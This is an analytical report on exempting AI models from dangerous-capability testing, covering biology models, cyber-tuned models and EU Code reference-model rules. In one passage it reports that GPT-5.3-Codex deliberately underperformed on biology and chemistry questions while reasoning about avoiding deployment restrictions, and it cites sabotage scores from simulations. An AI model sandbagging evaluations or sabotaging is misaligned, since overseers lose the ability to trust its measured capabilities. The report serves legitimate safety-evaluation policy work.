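Brixi and colleagues call this one of the most comprehensive risk assessments of a biological model so far, though they note that there are few others. The misuse tests they report cover human viruses but not toxins or harmful bacteria. Excluding human viruses from a model's training data also makes it less useful to people who develop vaccines against them.

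The team released the parameters, code and training data, and warned that further training for a particular task might undo the exclusion. The tests apply to the model as published, but anyone who downloads it can change it.

### How well the exclusion held

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. They measured the 7B version's knowledge of human viruses before and after that training.

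The exclusion was only partly effective. With little computation, the model regained a statistical grasp of viruses closely related to those in the new training data. It did much worse with more distant relatives. In one of the two virus groups the researchers examined, even prolonged training made no significant difference.

They also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their effect, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the experimental results and 1 means a perfect ranking. Further training raised the average score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded any viruses. Evo 2's internal representations contained some of the information before any further training.

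Wei and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on exclusion as their only defence. They also say their findings don't show a real-world threat, because the recovered abilities are modest and hard to exploit. They studied only one model and did not test whether it could generate working viral proteins. Other researchers who retrained Evo 2 got a similarly weak result. Their version scored 0.6 on one prediction task, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

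The comparison with ESM 2 is the most informative of these results. After retraining, Evo 2 performed about as well as ESM 2, an open model with no such safeguard, and neither was good at the task. On this measure, someone who undid the exclusion would therefore have gained little over what they could already download. That is reassuring about Evo 2, but it doesn't justify excusing a future model because its developer left out the dangerous data. If the next model is much better at biology in general, the capabilities its users recover may be much better too. A claim based on excluding data needs a test in which specialists try to reverse the exclusion.

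### Sorting more than a thousand tools

Evo 2 is unusually large and has received an unusual amount of attention. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the British think tank where Smith and colleagues work, compiled a global index to find out which other tools deserve concern. They defined eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. Their search found 1,131 tools, and they assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated each one for capabilities relevant to misuse and for how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into a single score.

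RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools (23%) were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 (26%) were "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the Red tools are open source.

These percentages don't apply to biological tools in general, because RAND and CLTR chose the 57 for being advanced. The share of Red tools among all 1,131 is probably much lower. Availability also counts towards the score, so an open tool can rank above an equally capable one that its developer keeps private. The index was meant to prioritise tools for deeper assessment, which might show that a Red tool is harmless in practice or that a Green one is harmful.

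Even so, the index weakens the claim that testing biology models would be unmanageable. No government could red-team 1,131 tools, most of them built by separate groups across 76 countries, but it could examine 13 closely and 15 more briefly. Keeping the list current is harder, because most of the 57 had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically and pass the most worrying on for expert review.

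Few developers have taken precautions of their own. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only about 3%, or roughly 11, had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, but if RAND's sample is representative, more tools warrant concern than have safeguards.

### What AI-designed sequences have done so far

Researchers have used genome models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. ScienceBlog reports that 16 of the designs worked, about 5.6% of those tried. The working viruses suppressed their target bacteria but not unrelated strains. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

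A success rate of one in eighteen is useful to a laboratory that can make and test a few hundred designs. The result shows that AI can write a working genome for a simple virus. It is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same for human viruses, which have to get past an immune system and spread between people, and which the developers had kept out of the training data. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the U.S. National Academies found that biological models still had limited ability to predict how an infection causes disease (pathogenesis).

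A more worrying finding concerns the software that companies making DNA to order use to check for dangerous requests. Zakaria describes research at Microsoft which found that AI-designed versions of harmful proteins could get past this software. The research prompted work on better detection. The finding is directly relevant to exemption because screening is one of the physical controls meant to stop dangerous designs from being made.

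### The case for leaving these models alone

Those who would exempt biology models point out that a design does no harm by itself. Someone has to choose a promising sequence, obtain the DNA, assemble it, grow the organism and test whether it behaves as predicted, and each step takes skill and equipment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepted a version of this argument for AI models in general, writing that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does. On this view, governments should focus on DNA suppliers and laboratories.

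The need for laboratory skill and equipment is a good reason to expect few attacks, but a design tool would help the people who already have both. There are few of them, and most have no wish to harm anyone, yet the laboratory work would not hold back a state weapons programme or a single disaffected scientist. The Microsoft finding also suggests that physical controls need to keep up with what the models can design. A government can both improve DNA order screening and test the most capable models.

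The practical objection is that academics build most of these tools. A six-person university group has no red team and may not know anyone qualified to judge whether its protein model could contribute to a weapon. GovAI notes that a handful of companies build the leading language models, while many research groups across many countries produce biological tools. Self-regulation is less likely to work among so many developers, and a strict rule in one country might move the work elsewhere.

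This is a strong argument against giving every group the duties of OpenAI or Google, but a weaker one against requiring any testing, since someone else can do most of the work. Wei and colleagues have published a set of genome-model tests that run on a computer, without a laboratory. RAND plans a calculator that will estimate a tool's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the characteristics and intended release that developers enter. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate, and a regulator should not accept it as one. But a small group could use it to decide when to ask for expert help, and a national testing body could then examine the few tools that need it.

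The strongest argument for restraint is the models' benefits. Evo 2 can help interpret mutations whose significance doctors don't know. The peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), also reports experiments confirming that the model can design DNA with a chosen pattern of accessibility, meaning how open each stretch is to the cell's machinery. One scientist interviewed by Zimmer hopes that AI-designed viruses could become tools for medicine, which already uses viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Much of this progress depends on openness, because researchers who can download a model can check it, improve it and use it for free. A testing regime that delayed every release by three months would slow thousands of harmless projects.

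But not every release needs testing. Twenty-nine of the 57 advanced tools in the index needed no action, and the proportion is presumably higher among ordinary tools. For a tool that raises concern, a delay of some weeks is a small drawback compared with an open release that nobody can reverse.

### Testing by capability

If neither compute nor narrowness identifies the risky biology models, the obvious alternative is to judge them by what they do. GovAI considers it an open question how well compute indicates risk in this field, and Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute. A rule based on the old threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered Evo 2, whose developers took more care than most, but missed small models built for riskier tasks.

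The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, makes a more useful distinction in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The paper concentrates on tools that materially contribute to designing, engineering or optimising something biological, or to planning experiments. It gives less attention to defensive and analytic tools, such as those for harmless classification, interpretation and quality control.

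A regulator could turn this into a first check that takes an afternoon. A model that only classifies images of cells could skip biological red-teaming based on a short written explanation. A model that generates proteins or genomes, or predicts how changes would affect a pathogen, would go on to automated tests. Specialists would then red-team the few models that scored high on those tests. If a model was open-weight, they would also try to restore anything the developer had removed.

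The check has to be based on what a model can do, because the task in its title may be only one of its uses. Evo 2 uses the same learned probabilities to interpret a patient's mutation, which is analysis, and to write a genome, which is design. AlphaFold 2 was also later used for more than the task in its title. A developer who calls a model "interpretive" should therefore have to show that it can't generate or rank new designs, or accept the tests.

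### Managed access

Testing is useful only if the developer can act on a worrying result. Chatbot developers can add filters and refusals, but a biology model has fewer places to put them, and Zakaria argues that safety frameworks built around such measures don't suit these tools. One alternative is managed access, controlling who may use a model and in what form.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents a framework in which the developer assigns the tool a risk level, offers tiers of access, and checks that users who want the higher tiers are legitimate. For example, a university might publish a version of its model trained without sensitive data and keep the full version on its own servers for researchers whose employer and project it has verified. A vaccine laboratory could then use the knowledge that Evo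 2's developers had to leave out of their model for all users.

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* places access controls on a continuum between fully open and fully closed release, and treats them as a complement to built-in safeguards. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, also begins with access controls. They suit biological design tools better than chatbots because the legitimate users of an advanced design tool are a fairly small group of professionals, most of whom have an institution that can vouch for them.

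Many scientists will still dislike managed access. Someone has to pay for the servers and check the applications, and a researcher at a little-known university in a poor country may wait longer than one at Stanford. Outsiders who can use a model only through a website can't examine it, so they are less likely to find its errors. These drawbacks are a reason to reserve managed access for the tools that need it, which developers can identify only by testing. Testing should also come before release, because restrictions added after people have downloaded a tool cover only later versions. At least eight of the 13 Red tools in RAND's index are already open source.

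## Which tests does a general model tuned for one field, such as coding, need?

Evo 2 can't answer a question about network intrusion because its developers trained it only on DNA. A coding model, by contrast, is usually a general language model that its developer has trained further on programming. The general model had already learned chemistry, biology and much else from its training text. The extra training improves the model's code and may weaken a few other skills, but most of the earlier knowledge remains, so a tester can't infer from the label "coding model" what the model is unable to do.

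### A coding model with High biological capability

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming jobs, on 5 February 2026. It combines one earlier model's coding ability with another's reasoning and professional knowledge, and OpenAI doesn't intend it for conversation. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI still tested it in all three of the company's tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

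The biology tests were four sets of questions about laboratory work. GPT-5.3-Codex beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 questions about failed virology experiments, but fell short of the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about errors in published protocols. It scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the other two sets. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, as it had the rest of the GPT-5 series, including an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If OpenAI had skipped these tests on the grounds that programmers don't ask about viruses, it might have released the model without the safeguards that go with that classification.

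The scores may also understate what the model knows. On one question set it refused to answer fully 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this doesn't correct for deliberately wrong answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases it mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment in its written reasoning. A coding model's poor biology score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it appears to be.

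### Why OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced security flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It uses one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's threshold on all three.

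The model improved most clearly in simulated network attacks, solving 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The two models were equal on professional-level security puzzles. On the consistency test, which uses flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. That is a difference of about three attempts, since the test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each. The network simulations are therefore the main evidence for a higher classification.

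Passing all three tests does not prove that a model has High capability. OpenAI describes the results as "necessary but not sufficient", partly because the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest set, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI said it could not rule out High capability and would therefore apply the safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

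The more cautious wording is better supported, and it rightly allows OpenAI to apply the classification without waiting for proof. Waiting might have meant getting that proof from an attack, whereas a classification that was too high would make some security professionals verify their identity unnecessarily.

Specialisation gave the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex only a short lead. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. In Irregular's tests, the older general model GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories of shorter challenges, although the comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models in different software.

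Coding skill also matters for AI self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of writing and debugging code. OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement at the level of a good mid-career research engineer, and it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex does not reach it. The model did about as well as its predecessor at making changes to a large internal codebase, and slightly worse at diagnosing 20 real problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects.

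Apollo found a bigger change in a related ability, sabotage. When told to sabotage another model in a simple simulation, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. Most claims to exemption are arguments of this type.

### A version for the life sciences

In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the base model went through the company's full set of safety evaluations, including targeted red-teaming for biology and cyber. OpenAI therefore had to decide which of those evaluations to repeat on the new model.

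OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) classifies the model as High but below Critical. OpenAI repeated the biology tests and included two on design, which resemble the work of specialised biology models. In one, the model had to pick the only protein of five that binds to a target, when AlphaFold 2 had rated all five highly. OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level of concern. In the other, the model had to design DNA that certain proteins would bind to. It fell well short of the level of concern, which was beating a free design program 80% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of six evaluations.

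The specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on the virology and biological-threat questions, even though these fall within its field. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computation on its answers. OpenAI attributes the result to not having trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on those subjects.

The safeguards changed more than the scores did. OpenAI trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse requests that would help make a weapon. No automated filter blocks unsafe answers in real time. The main protection is vetting applicants' research purpose, governance and security. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world can apply since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The biology tests show how much depends on that vetting, because approved users get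 a High model that refuses less.

OpenAI tested the model much less outside biology. It found the model's cyber capabilities "at or below the level of GPT-5.5" but published no scores. For self-improvement, it relied on its assessment of GPT-5.5 because the new training data was unrelated to AI research. Both decisions are reasonable, since life-science data is unlikely to teach a model to hack. But GPT-5.5 sometimes completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so a drug-discovery assistant built on it still needs cyber safeguards, and OpenAI kept the ones GPT-5.5 already had.

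### Cyber versions of general models

A "cyber" version of a model may be better at security work than its base model, or it may only refuse less. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure in May 2026, differs from its base model mostly in refusing less. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it did not intend this first preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

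Capability results for GPT-5.5 should carry over to a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is trained to refuse fewer security requests, if testers obtained those results with the safeguards off. But real users now get something closer to the version that only testers used to see. OpenAI compensates with stronger identity checks, account controls and monitoring. It reports no results for GPT-5.5-Cyber outside cybersecurity. It would have been useful to know whether the training also made the model refuse fewer dangerous biology requests.

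*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a small, fast model that Google tuned to find, confirm and repair software flaws. In a fixed number of runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it found 55 distinct confirmed flaws. The ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. A cyber test of the ordinary model would therefore have underestimated the tuned one.

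Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber followed in September. It shares its core with the general Gemini 3.8 Flash, but has looser cyber safeguards and is available only to trusted defenders. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports only cyber results for the model, and none for biology. In an internal test covering 20 programming languages, it found flaws more than 70% of the time.

For the general version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached none of the company's capability thresholds. It adds that 3.8 Flash shows no material increase in the fields Google DeepMind's framework covers, but does not mention the Cyber version. If that conclusion is right for biology, it probably holds for the Cyber version too, because the two versions share a core and security training teaches little virology. But it can't settle whether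 cyber capability materially increased in the Cyber version, which Google offers because of its cyber ability. Even for the general version, the claim of no material increase in cyber capability needs scores to support it, because Google credits security training with some of the coding and reasoning gains in the shared core.

| Model | Biology | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Tested; treated as High | Tested; treated as High | Tested; below High |
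| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Tested; treated as High | At or below GPT-5.5; no scores | Inherited from GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No result given | Little gain intended over GPT-5.5 | No result given |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | No result given | Benchmark scores, but no threshold result | No result given |

### Programs built only to find software flaws

Some security programs take in source code and return a list of suspected flaws. Many apply fixed rules, and a developer could train a small model to do the same job. Such a program contains no information about biological viruses and cannot answer questions about them, so a biology test would produce an error message or nonsense. The developer can justify omitting that test with a one-paragraph explanation.

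Many newer programs have a general model inside. CodeMender, Google's code-security agent, calls Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber many times and combines the results into one report. OpenAI's Codex Security works out how someone might attack software, checks suspected flaws in isolation and proposes repairs for a person to review. The model inside may contain a great deal of biological knowledge, but users can't reach it if they can only submit code and receive security reports.

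The biology exemption then applies to the program, not the model. It ends if the developer adds a chat window or sells direct access to the model. A tester should also check whether someone can get other kinds of answers by hiding a question in the submitted code.

Cyber testing remains necessary in every case. An intruder can use a list of unrepaired flaws, and a program may confirm a flaw by showing that it can be exploited. Google advertised Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for the defensive tasks of finding, validating and patching flaws. Popa and Flynn report that Google's cloud researchers used the model to secure the company's own systems. In two hours it found several serious flaws, and it then wrote an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) that worked every time.

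### How evaluators weigh the benefit to defenders

A developer of a flaw-finding program will point out that defenders need it, and OpenAI accounts for this by sorting requests by risk. GPT-5.3-Codex helps fully with everyday security questions. Logged-in users can also do riskier work, such as scanning many systems for weaknesses, but OpenAI monitors them and asks those who do a lot of it to verify their identity. The model should refuse to help with unauthorised or destructive acts, such as stealing data from someone else's computers.

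In this scheme, the benefit to defenders affects who gets a capability and under what conditions, but it doesn't reduce the capability score or replace the test. Testing should come first, because nobody can weigh a benefit against a risk they haven't measured.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends measuring the risk by starting from threat scenarios and identifying the attack stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. Evaluators could measure the benefit to defenders in the same way, by asking which flaws a company would miss without the model but find and fix with it.

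Defenders have some advantages. They usually have the source code, they can scan it before release, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Restricting access to a model also gives them a head start, which is Google's reason for giving its cyber models to governments and trusted partners first. The main counterargument is speed, and Popa and Flynn themselves warn that AI agents are becoming able to find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. An intruder needs only one open flaw, while a repair must be reviewed, released and installed, and some equipment never receives it.

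The balance therefore depends heavily on how well a program repairs the flaws it finds. Google says it prioritized repair over exploitation when it developed Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Its Chrome security team found that the model produced 2.6 times as many correct repairs as the best commercial models. This is good evidence that the model benefits Google, which has a large security staff to review the repairs, but weaker evidence that it would benefit a small hospital. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of repair, the model succeeded on 47.2% of first attempts, about the same as a leading, more expensive model. A developer who wants credit for helping defenders should report repair rates like these alongside the number of flaws found.

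### Can small or cheap models do serious cyber work?

Developers may also argue that their model is too small or too cheap to matter. In April 2026 Anthropic published examples of old software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort then showed the relevant pieces of code to eight much smaller models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler flaw in another system, one small model explained the whole problem and another called the code safe.

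Recognising flaws is of limited use if a model also reports them in code that has none. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models had to search a whole file. Semgrep tried three leading commercial models and two open ones, eight times each on two of the flaws Anthropic had described, and none found either flaw reliably. They did much better when given only the function that contained the flaw. All three commercial models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, and the open Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven. Semgrep also objects that Fort's prompts gave away too much about how the flaws worked.

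Both authors have a commercial interest. Fort's company, AISLE, has its own flaw-finding system and argues that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning software and recommends narrowing the search with conventional tools before using a model. But their results are compatible. Small models can recognise some serious flaws once something else has narrowed the search, and finding the right place to look is hard for large models too. An attacker could write a program that splits software into functions and submits each one to a small model, though this would produce many false alarms. Testers who only ask a small model to search a whole file would miss this risk.

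A cheap model can also be highly capable. By July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well on AISI's long simulated attack, where it fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already below the frontier.

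Attackers can run a cheap model many more times than an expensive one for the same money. When Google let CodeMender call Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times for each report, the small model was competitive with much larger ones on a standard flaw-finding test. Testers should therefore compare models at equal cost as well as at an equal number of attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies Luna as High in both cyber and biology, like the flagship, even though Luna is the fastest and most cost-efficient model in its family. OpenAI kept both classifications when it updated Luna in August.

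### Choosing the tests for a specialised model

Suppose a company tunes a capable general model to maintain old banking software. It should run the full cyber tests on the tuned version, with the tools its customers will have, because the training may have improved the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. For the same reason, it should also run the full AI self-improvement tests if the base model was already a strong programmer.

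Whether the company can shorten the biology tests depends on how thoroughly someone tested the base model. If specialists tested it with its safeguards off, a few question sets can show whether the tuned version still performs about the same. If nobody tested the base model, the tuned version needs the biology tests that the base model would have needed, even if it specialises in banking software.

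For a life-sciences version, the company would mostly test biology and chemistry, including design tasks and the use of specialised biology tools, and check cyber capabilities more briefly. For a version that mainly refuses less, it would focus on the remaining safeguards and on whether people who shouldn't have access can get an account.

| Type of system | Tests it can leave out | Tests it can shorten if the base model was well tested | Tests that become more urgent |
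|---|---|---|---|
| Program that only takes in code and lists flaws | Biology, manipulation | None | Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws |
| General model tuned for coding | None | Biology, manipulation | Cyber, AI self-improvement |
| General model tuned for the life sciences | None | Cyber, AI self-improvement, manipulation | Biology and chemistry, including design |
| Cyber version that mainly refuses less | None | Capability tests in all fields | Remaining safeguards, vetting of users |

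In the EU, a provider whose model has systemic risk can use this reasoning to decide how deeply to test for each of the Code's four specified risks, but not to drop any of them.

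## When can a model rely on tests done on another model?

Developers usually release smaller, cheaper versions of a large model with it or soon after, and updates within months. Instead of running a full set of tests on each one, a developer may argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already tested. This ground for exemption has the most detailed rules, which Samwald and colleagues set out in Appendix 2 of the EU Code of Practice. Developers can use it for a model of any scope, including a specialised version of a general model.

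The appendix applies to providers of models with systemic risk. A small model outside that class has no risk-testing duties under the Code that could be reduced. Providers compare models one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for lighter treatment for biological weapons but not for cyber attacks.

### Choosing a reference model

The provider starts by picking a "safe reference model", an accepted model to compare the new one with. For a given risk, a model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

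- It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. A newer model qualifies once its provider has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and given the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its tests and its safeguards.
- The provider making the comparison knows enough about the reference's design, capabilities, typical behaviour and safeguards.
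- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models to use them as references. To use another company's model, it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the trained parameters. Google therefore couldn't use a closed OpenAI model as its reference. Even if the other model is open-weight, the company may lack details of how it was trained.

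The rule about dates is lenient, because a model from spring 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody put it through an assessment like the Code's. This matters less for each new generation of flagship models, because a model can only rely on a reference that is at least as capable as itself. It still matters for small models, some of which may be no more capable today than the leading models of early 2025.

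### Comparing the new model with the reference

Under the Code, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a risk if it passes three checks. One is that the provider, after identifying the risks, does not foresee any way the new model could cause harm that differs materially from the scenarios for the reference model. Suppose the reference model only answers questions, while the new model can also operate a computer. Even if both score the same on a security exam, the new model fails this check for cyber risk because it could carry out an attack itself.

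The provider must also run light-weight benchmarks that are state of the art and quick enough to repeat on every model. Every relevant score must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

The remaining check is for known differences that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, such as a new architecture, extra tools or weaker safeguards. Benchmarks may not reveal these differences. A model that refuses far fewer dangerous virology questions than its predecessor would fail this check, even if it knows no more virology.

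In these comparisons, "model" means a single version. If a provider compares the best-protected version of its new model with the reference, it can't apply the result to a version with fewer safeguards.

The provider must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its information. Samwald and colleagues give no figure or formula. One possible method comes from drug trials, where researchers often have to show that a new medicine is not meaningfully worse than an old one. Applied to AI models, the provider would accept the comparison only if:

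(new score − reference score) + 1.96 × standard error ≤ largest harmless increase

The left side is the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest real difference that is plausible given the results. The right side is the largest increase that the provider can show would not materially raise the risk. The provider has to justify that figure before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could pick one that lets the model pass.

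### An example with invented scores

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller one. It has decided that an increase of up to three percentage points would be harmless in either field. All the figures below are invented.

| Risk | Test | Reference | Smaller model | Difference | Largest plausible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2,000 questions | 62% | 61% | −1 point | +2.0 points |
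| Cyber offence | 200 tasks | 41% | 52% | +11 points | +20.7 points |

For two models that each answer *n* questions, the standard error is:

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores as fractions. In biology it comes to 1.54 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 and adding the difference of −1 gives 2.0, which is below the limit of three. The smaller model passes.

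With only 200 biology questions, the same scores would give a largest plausible difference of 8.5 points, and the company could not rule out a substantial increase. A short benchmark can therefore make two models look equal when one is much better. (The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise result.)

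The smaller model does not qualify in cyber because it scores well above the reference model. If it also matches the reference in chemistry and the rest of CBRN, and passes the other checks, it qualifies for CBRN only. The company must put it through the full process for cyber offence. Loss of control and harmful manipulation need separate comparisons.

The company should also ask whether the improvement in cyber affects the conclusion about biology. A model that has become better at programming may also be better at operating specialised biology software, and written questions would not show this.

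### What the provider can skip, and what it still has to do

| Duty under the Code | Does it fall away? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Yes, for the risk concerned |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes, for the risk concerned |
| A new Model Report every six months, for the provider's most capable models | Yes, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
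| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Yes |
| Publishing a summary of the safety framework | Only if all the provider's models qualify |
| Identifying risks and writing scenarios | No |
| Running the benchmarks for the comparison | No |
| Sending the AI Office a Model Report | No |
| Safeguards, monitoring after release and incident reports | No |

The Model Report must explain how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions, and why no outside evaluator took part. The AI Office therefore sees this reasoning even if the company doesn't publish it. The rule on published summaries is loosely worded. It refers to a "similarly safe or safer model" without specifying a risk, although a model earns that status for one risk at a time. The company in the example should publish a summary, since its model has not earned that status for cyber risk.

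The Code is less clear about how far a provider may cut its own testing. It does not expressly excuse a similarly safe model from internal evaluations, but it says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and providers needn't duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes this to allow lighter evaluations that confirm the model stays within established bounds. That is a sensible reading, but the Code gives no permission to stop internal testing altogether.

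A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped on the newer model, which is a long time to keep selling a model based on a comparison that no longer holds.

The provider must also update its Model Report within a reasonable time if something, such as a serious incident involving a similar model, seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's definition of "similar model" includes safe reference models. If someone used the reference model in a major cyber attack, the provider would have to reconsider the newer model well before the six months were up.

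### The exemption from security measures

The Code separately exempts a model from its rules on protecting models against theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. The provider then doesn't have to follow security measures such as encrypting the parameters, limiting who can access them and guarding against dishonest employees. The likely reason is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

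This exemption has no effect on testing, so a company whose model is weaker than a downloadable one must still assess all four specified risks. The comparison between the two models is also much less detailed than the one in Appendix 2, with no required benchmarks and no safety margin of its own.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field. A closed model might write worse code than the best open-weight model but know more about viruses. Its theft would add to the biological risk, so the exemption makes sense only if the open-weight model is at least as good in every field that matters for systemic risk.

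If open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones within four to seven months, as AISI found for cyber, many closed models could become exempt within a year of release. Their providers would still have commercial reasons to protect them.

### GPT-4.1, released without a safety report

OpenAI used a similar argument before the Code existed. It released GPT-4.1 in three sizes on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers. Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025) notes that the models scored higher on coding tests than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* puts the gain over GPT-4o at 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI did not publish a system card, the safety report that usually comes with its major models.

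Some AI researchers criticised the omission. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a major advance and didn't need the same checks as more advanced models (Windows Report, *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model added no new modalities or ways of interacting and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He called the safety considerations substantial but different from those for frontier models.

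Heidecke's defence resembles two of the Code's checks. If people use a model in the same ways as before, new scenarios are less likely, and if it is no more capable than o3, it probably adds little danger. But "intelligence" is too general a measure, so a developer relying on the comparison would need separate scores for biology and cyber, especially for a model whose main selling point was better programming. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have checked the comparison when GPT-4.1 came out.

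A month later, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a website for safety results, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). The hub covered four kinds of text-based test: whether models produce forbidden content, whether people can trick them into doing so, how often they make factual errors, and which instructions they follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI described the results as a snapshot and a subset of its safety work. None of these tests measures how well a model can break into a network or help with work on viruses, so the critics still lacked the evidence to judge the comparison with o3.

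### How GPT-4.1 behaved in Anthropic's tests

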